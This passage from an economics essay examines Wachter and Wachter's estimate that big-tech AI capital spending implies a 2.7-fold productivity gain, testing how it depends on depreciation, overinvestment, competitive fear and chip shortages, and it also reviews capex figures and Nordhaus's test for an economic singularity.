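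The two figures add up to 4.0 percent without AI and 7.7 percent with it at every level of risk aversion, which affects only how the increase is divided between them. The total matters more to an investor choosing between risky assets. At the official depreciation rates from the first section, the increase in the total raises the user cost of an office building by 57 percent and that of a computer by only 11 percent.

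### How the 2.7 depends on depreciation

In the formula, the depreciation rate determines both how much of the new spending is replacement and the size of the 2022 capital stock, which Wachter and Wachter infer from spending. The table shows the results of their equation at other depreciation rates. It also shows the result of adding up the stock year by year, since most of the spending comes late in the period.

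| Depreciation rate | Implied 2022 stock (billion dollars) | Productivity factor from the formula | Factor with actual timing | Factor from the formula if the 2022 stock were known to be 620 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,214 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 1,033 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 620 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 517 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 48% | 323 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

If AI capital lasts longer, the companies must have owned more of it in 2022, so the same spending is a smaller proportional increase. If someone had measured the 2022 stock, a longer lifetime would instead mean a larger proportional increase. A good count of that stock would therefore help more than a better estimate of how long chips last.

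Wachter and Wachter report the 15 percent case in an appendix. It assumes that buildings and power equipment make up a third of the AI capital stock and depreciate 5 percent a year, while computing equipment makes up the rest and depreciates 20 percent a year. If buildings and power equipment instead received a third of yearly spending, they would make up two thirds of the stock, because they depreciate more slowly. The average rate would then be 10 percent and the factor 1.9.

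They still use 2.7 as their main figure in the 15 percent case, arguing that a real change in productivity shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. That is true of productivity itself, but the 2.7 came from the same formula with a different assumed rate. Using 2.2 instead, the GDP gains in the three scenarios are about 5, 15 and 39 percent.

Ordinary hardware progress may also account for some of the factor. If computation per dollar improves by 27.5 percent a year (*GATE*'s starting rate) from 2022 to 2027, the model's companies would want about 1.8 times as much capital, in dollars, without any other advance. The remaining improvement would then be only about 1.5-fold.

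### If the companies are wrong

Investment shows what companies believe, and Jessica Wachter agrees that the paper assumes they invest sensibly. The model can also show what happens if they don't. Suppose the companies build 2.7 times as much AI capital and productivity does not rise. Each dollar of capital then earns 21 cents a year and loses 25 cents of its value, a net return of about −4 percent. The companies break even if productivity rises by a third. If it doubles, they earn about 8 percent, roughly half of what they required.

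The spending also doesn't show whether the productivity gain has already arrived. The same capital stock would be worth building if productivity had already risen 1.9-fold and had an even chance of rising another 1.9-fold the next year, or if it had not risen yet but had an even chance of rising 4.9-fold. The GDP forecasts would be very different in the two cases.

Cheap funding could also account for part of the boom. If optimism lowered the required return from 15 to 10 percent, the productivity factor needed would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. Caballero's point about high asset prices matters here, because the required return would rise again if the optimism faded after companies had built the data centres.

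Jessica Wachter compares the AI buildout to the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which companies overbuilt but people eventually used. Overbuilding chips is riskier because, at 25 percent annual depreciation, a chip bought today keeps less than a quarter of its value after five years, which leaves little time for demand to catch up. But if companies stopped buying chips, depreciation would also return their stock to its earlier level in about three and a half years.

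### Fear of falling behind

A company may also invest to protect the profits it already has. Suppose it earns 100 billion dollars a year and sees a 20 percent chance of losing that income for good unless it builds AI capacity. At a required return of 10 percent, the income is worth a trillion dollars, so removing the risk is worth 200 billion. The company could rationally spend that much on chips that add nothing to its income. Someone using the break-even calculation would then mistake the spending for confidence in AI's productivity.

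Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a winner-take-all race can produce too much investment. As a check, they treat each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is large for every company. But the five companies can't all be the sole survivor, and the check applies the same break-even condition to each, so it can't test whether that condition holds.

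Market power would bias the estimate the other way. A monopolist holds back supply to keep prices high, so a given amount of investment would imply a larger productivity gain.

### Chip shortages

In the model, a chip shortage strengthens the inference, even though some of the spending then pays for higher prices instead of more chips. If the price of AI capital rises by 50 percent, the companies' spending increases their stock only 1.9-fold, but each unit has to earn 50 percent more to be worth buying, so the productivity factor they must expect rises to about 3.6. If companies can't get all the chips they want at any price, their spending also understates how much they want to invest.

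There is some evidence that component prices and supply delays both affect AI spending. Meta attributed part of an increase in its 2026 budget to higher component prices. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Supply limits may also explain the timing of investment. With the usual quadratic adjustment costs, investment jumps after a single boom and then slows. Actual spending has accelerated, so Wachter and Wachter drop those costs and assume that, from 2029, companies close a third of the remaining gap each year. Spending would also accelerate if expectations of what AI can do were repeatedly revised upward, but that would contradict the assumption of one boom before 2024.

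### How much goes to compute and robots

The five companies' spending has grown much faster than the American economy.

| Year | Spending (billion dollars) | Relative to American GDP | Relative to American private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

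The percentages are approximate. The spending is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses, but it leaves out smaller AI builders that invested about 40 billion dollars in 2025. Even the 2026 total is about 3 percent of the 25 trillion dollars that *GATE*'s planner would spend in its first year.

Newer figures are slightly higher than the 690 billion dollars that Wachter and Wachter assumed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would spend in 2026. The four companies now expect to spend 720 to 740 billion that year. Fitzgerald reports that they spent more than 210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 percent from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate near 800 billion for the largest cloud companies, including finance leases and customers' prepayments.

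The companies are running out of their own money to invest, as their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to 62 billion dollars. Unless AI income rises quickly, they will need lenders and shareholders to fund further growth on this scale.

Google's accounts contain rare data on the split between compute and ordinary capital. About 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment and about 35 percent to data centres. If the other companies divide their spending the same way, compute accounts for about 9 percent of American private fixed investment in 2026.

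As in the second section, the split of the stock between servers and data centres depends on how fast spending grows. If 65 percent of spending goes to servers and 35 percent to data centres, and servers lose 20 percent of their value a year and data centres 5 percent, then servers make up nearly 60 percent of the stock when spending grows by 50 percent a year. If spending levelled off permanently at the same split, their share would eventually fall to about a third.

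The five companies' computing capacity grew by an estimated 70 percent in 2025 and will roughly double in 2026, assuming that servers' share of spending stays constant, 7 percent of chips fail each year and computation per dollar improves at *GATE*'s rate. The value of their AI capital grows more slowly, by about 60 percent in 2026 at Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate.

Robot spending is much harder to separate from other spending. Amazon named AI, chips, robotics and satellites as reasons for its original 200-billion-dollar budget for 2026, but the budget is a single total. Davidson and Hadshar put the most recent doubling of robots at six years, which implies growth of about 12 percent a year, far slower than compute. This slow growth fits the threshold models, in which robots attract little investment until they can do enough of a person's job.

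### Nordhaus's test

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) proposes several tests of whether an economy is approaching a growth explosion, defined there as growth above 20 percent a year. One test is the share of information capital, such as computers and software, in the total capital stock, which should rise before growth accelerates and eventually approach 100 percent.

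The prediction comes from a model in which information capital improves rapidly and every other input counts as labour. It holds only if the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above 1. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and 10 percent yearly improvement, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, and becomes explosive after about 70 years.

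Nordhaus extrapolated the trend from 1960 to 2012 and found that information capital would not reach 80 percent of the capital stock within a century. Its share was rising, but mainly because of intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now follows 12 such indicators for the United States. In the July 2026 update, the share of information-processing equipment in business equipment counts as "mild evidence" of a transformation. This share has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s, when no growth explosion followed. The share of software and research in business capital counts as "strong evidence", but growth in output and productivity looks normal. Overall, the Lab sees no decisive evidence.

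The label "strong" is generous because the tracker compares each indicator with a range simulated from data up to 2019 and centred on its 2010 level. An indicator can therefore score highly by continuing an old trend, as software and research have done. A more direct sign of machines building machines would be a rise in the share of electronics spending that goes to capital instead of workers, counted along the whole supply chain. That share is flat or slightly falling.

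The Lab dropped Nordhaus's test of a rising capital-to-output ratio because capital might accumulate early in a transformation and produce far more per dollar later. The share of information capital has a related problem, since capital that wears out quickly accumulates slowly. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, AI capital will be only about 2 percent of American private capital by the end of 2026, although it receives about 14 percent of investment.

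Extrapolation is no more reliable now than it was for Nordhaus. If AI capital kept growing by about 60 percent a year, it would pass 80 percent of total capital in about 12 years. But at that pace, AI spending would exceed all of American output within nine years, unless output started growing much faster.

A low share of investment in compute and robots doesn't rule out explosive growth either. In Binder's input-output economy, they receive only about 5 percent of investment at the maximum growth rate, so such an economy could double every year and still fail Nordhaus's test.
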